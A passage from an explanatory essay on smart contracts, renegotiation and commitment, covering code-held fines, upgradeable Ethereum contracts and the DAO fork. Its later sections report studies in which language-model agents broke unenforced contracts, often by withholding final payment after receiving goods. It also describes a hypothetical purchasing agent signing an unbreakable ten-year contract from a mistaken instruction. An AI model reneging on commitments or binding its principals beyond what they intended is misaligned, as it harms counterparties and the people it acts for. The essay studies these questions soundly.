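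Suppose each fisherman had first put $60 into a program that destroyed the money if he didn't fish. Refusing to work would then have cost him $60 as well as his wages, and the company couldn't have offered to waive the fine. His threat to stop work would have been less believable, although the company would still have been free to pay him more. Fishermen with a genuine grievance would also have lost the money if they refused to work. Holden and Malani mention evidence that these fishermen may have reasonably thought their nets were inadequate.

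Fixed fines can also repair the report-and-challenge mechanism described earlier. There, a seller whose challenge failed owed 40 to a third party, and the parties preferred to renegotiate and share the money. They can't do this if a program holds the 40 from the start and destroys it as soon as the buyer refuses the test offer.

The mechanism works with the lower test price of 8, even though the parties can still trade after a refusal. A buyer who has lied about an adapted unit does better by accepting the test offer than by refusing it and bargaining afterwards, so the seller can safely challenge the lie. Destroying the 40 is safer than paying it to an outsider, who could bribe the buyer to refuse.

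This supports Holden and Malani's claim about fines. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts?* (2017), they also claimed that blockchains could make original contracts "unable to be renegotiated". The option that lapses at midnight is a counterexample, because the parties can replace its terms without changing the program.

Holden and Malani accept that governments could ban such contracts, but think this is unlikely because both parties want the terms when they sign. They also accept that a blockchain can't remove each party's small doubts about what the other knows, which can disrupt these mechanisms. Gans questions whether a blockchain can prevent renegotiation when the stakes are high enough for the parties to go to court. A judge may be unable to reverse a payment on the ledger but could order the recipient to repay it, unless the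 program destroyed the money instead of paying it to someone.

### Who can still change the code

Many smart contracts are easier to change than they appear. On Ethereum, the most widely used platform for them, nobody can edit a contract's code after its release. But a contract can pass its work to a second contract, and its developer can keep the right to replace the second one later. Users then deal with the same address under new terms. Developers need an arrangement like this to fix security flaws.

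Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022) found 1.4 million contracts that pass on their work in this way, including 8,225 unique contracts that somebody could upgrade. They searched only for certain common designs. Jin, Liu and Monperrus (2025), in *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum*, counted 41 million live contracts at the end of 2024, so upgradeable ones might seem rare.

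But a count of contracts understates the importance of those that can change. Jin and colleagues report that the three contracts that others depend on most can all change. In 2024, the median transaction that used any contract involved four contracts. A contract whose own code is fixed may therefore rely on others whose code can change. For example, if the supplier's deposit is in a digital currency whose issuer can upgrade the currency's contract, the issuer may be able to release or freeze the money.

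Even fixed contracts depend on the people who run the ledger. Vatiero's *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts* describes what happened in 2016 after an attacker diverted $50–60 million from the DAO, an online investment fund built from smart contracts on Ethereum. A majority of Ethereum's community voted to undo the transfers and changed the ledger so that the fund's backers could recover their money. About 15% of the miners, whose computers validated transactions at the time, opposed the change and kept the original ledger running. Both versions survived, and the original is now called Ethereum Classic.

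This was a case of limited commitment rather than renegotiation. The attacker never agreed to the change, and a majority of the community could abandon the promise of an unchangeable ledger without everyone's consent.

Despite this episode, a supplier and customer who regret locking up 100 in an ordinary contract can't expect thousands of strangers to rewrite a ledger for them. A fixed contract may therefore be least secure when a great deal of money depends on it.

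Vatiero also worries that a majority could act in its own interest. If many customers owed fines under similar contracts, they might try to change the ledger to cancel all the fines. Suppliers could keep using the old version, as the minority did after the DAO theft, but they would no longer be sure of recovering their investments. Control of a ledger can also be concentrated, as in 2016, when three groups of miners had 61% of the computing power on Ethereum.

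### How language-model agents keep their agreements

A ledger can transfer money automatically, but an agent still has to choose whether to carry out most of what it promises. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main setting, a customer and a caterer had an 11-week contract for pizza, pasta and soup, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Nobody enforced the contract, and the models' instructions were simply to maximise their own utility.

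Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that complied for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of these games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, usually because it withheld the final payment after receiving all the food. Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts as a supplier. The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil.

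Standard theory predicts that an agent will withhold the last payment when there is no court and no future business to lose. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are less honest than people with the same incentives.

The models broke far fewer contracts when they were instructed not to cheat first or told that they would deal with the other side again. The rate fell to between 3% and 13%, though their earnings fell too. This suggests that owners can make their agents fairly reliable. But an owner can also withdraw the instruction, and the other side usually can't see it, so an agent's good behaviour so far is weak evidence of a commitment.

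The models also negotiated their own contracts. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they never included a clause for events such as a missed delivery unless prompted. In one environment with very unpredictable prices and supplies, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. Telling the models to include clauses for unexpected events did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

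The agents were not allowed to renegotiate or even communicate after signing, so the study does not show whether they would have used renegotiation to repair bad contracts or to exploit each other.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what happens when software enforces the agents' promises. They used six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all older or smaller than those in Sajja and colleagues' study. Each model played a board game against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Players needed coloured chips to cross the board and could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without enforcement, the models broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

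In one treatment, the players negotiated a contract before the game, and a program then made the agreed payments. Their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another treatment, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model judged at each move whether the contract applied. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with the ordinary-language contract.

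The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of moves, usually too few for both players to finish. Players with coded contracts made further deals during the game. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many deals, and when they declined one, they usually cited the existing contract. So the coded contracts worked best when later agreements filled their gaps.

Wyse and colleagues also leave renegotiation to future work. Their results show that automatic enforcement can prevent breach, but not what happens when both players want to drop a promise.

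### What happens to the gaps

If agents leave out important contingencies, fixed code makes the omissions harder to correct. Vatiero gives the example of a rental car with a smart contract that stops it from starting if the renter has missed a payment. The car's owner has an accident and needs the renter to drive to a hospital, but the renter's digital wallet is empty. With an ordinary contract they would leave at once and settle the bill later, but with the smart contract they first have to make a new agreement, although both want the same thing.

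A second contract might be quick in this case. The owner could send the renter the missing payment, which the program would then pass back to the owner. The freedom to make side deals weakened the option at 15, but here it would let the owner get to hospital.

Side deals don't help when only one party wants a change. In a case that Vatiero discusses, the aluminium producer Alcoa had agreed to a price that rose with an index of wholesale prices. When oil prices jumped in 1973–74, Alcoa's electricity costs rose much faster than the index, and a court later adjusted the contract in its favour. Under a smart contract, the price would have stayed as agreed, and Alcoa's customer would have had no reason to accept a higher one. But suppliers have less reason to plan for rising costs if they expect a court to rescue them.

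In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give to AI systems are like incomplete contracts, because nobody can specify in advance what a system should do in every situation. Human contracts have gaps too, but law and custom help to fill them. A person hired to move boxes understands not to knock over a vase on the way, but a machine rewarded only for moving boxes might knock it over.

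There is reason to be careful about letting AI agents make commitments that nobody can correct, because the instructions behind them may be mistaken. Suppose a company tells its AI purchasing agent to make sure the factory never runs out of steel, and the agent signs an unbreakable contract for ten years' supply. The company can correct the instruction the next day, but it still has to pay for the steel. It could limit the damage by capping how much money the agent can commit, but this would also limit the promises the agent can make.

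### Stronger promises or a different person in charge

Software can make some commitments stronger than human institutions do. Courts often refuse to enforce penalties or bans on revision, but a program can destroy a deposit on schedule whatever the parties later want. This argument is strongest when the sum is modest, the program controls it entirely, and there is reliable evidence about when to pay it out.

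Outside those limits, software often shifts the power to revise a commitment to someone else. That could be the owner who writes the agent's instructions, the developer who can upgrade a contract, the company that supplies the sensor readings, or the majority that runs the ledger. If one developer supplies the agents on both sides of a deal, a single update could change how both of them bargain.

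Whether the power to rewrite a program undermines a commitment depends on who holds that power and what they stand to gain. If the customer can rewrite the program that holds the supplier's deposit, the supplier has little protection. An outsider with no stake in the deal is less of a threat, though the parties may try to bribe the outsider, as they might with Dewatripont and Maskin's third party.

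The power to revise can also be limited by a delay. If an upgrade takes effect only after 30 days' notice, it can't affect a contract with less than 30 days left, and parties to a longer contract can try to renegotiate or leave before the terms change. The developer can still fix ordinary mistakes, but not quickly enough to stop an attacker who is already draining the account.
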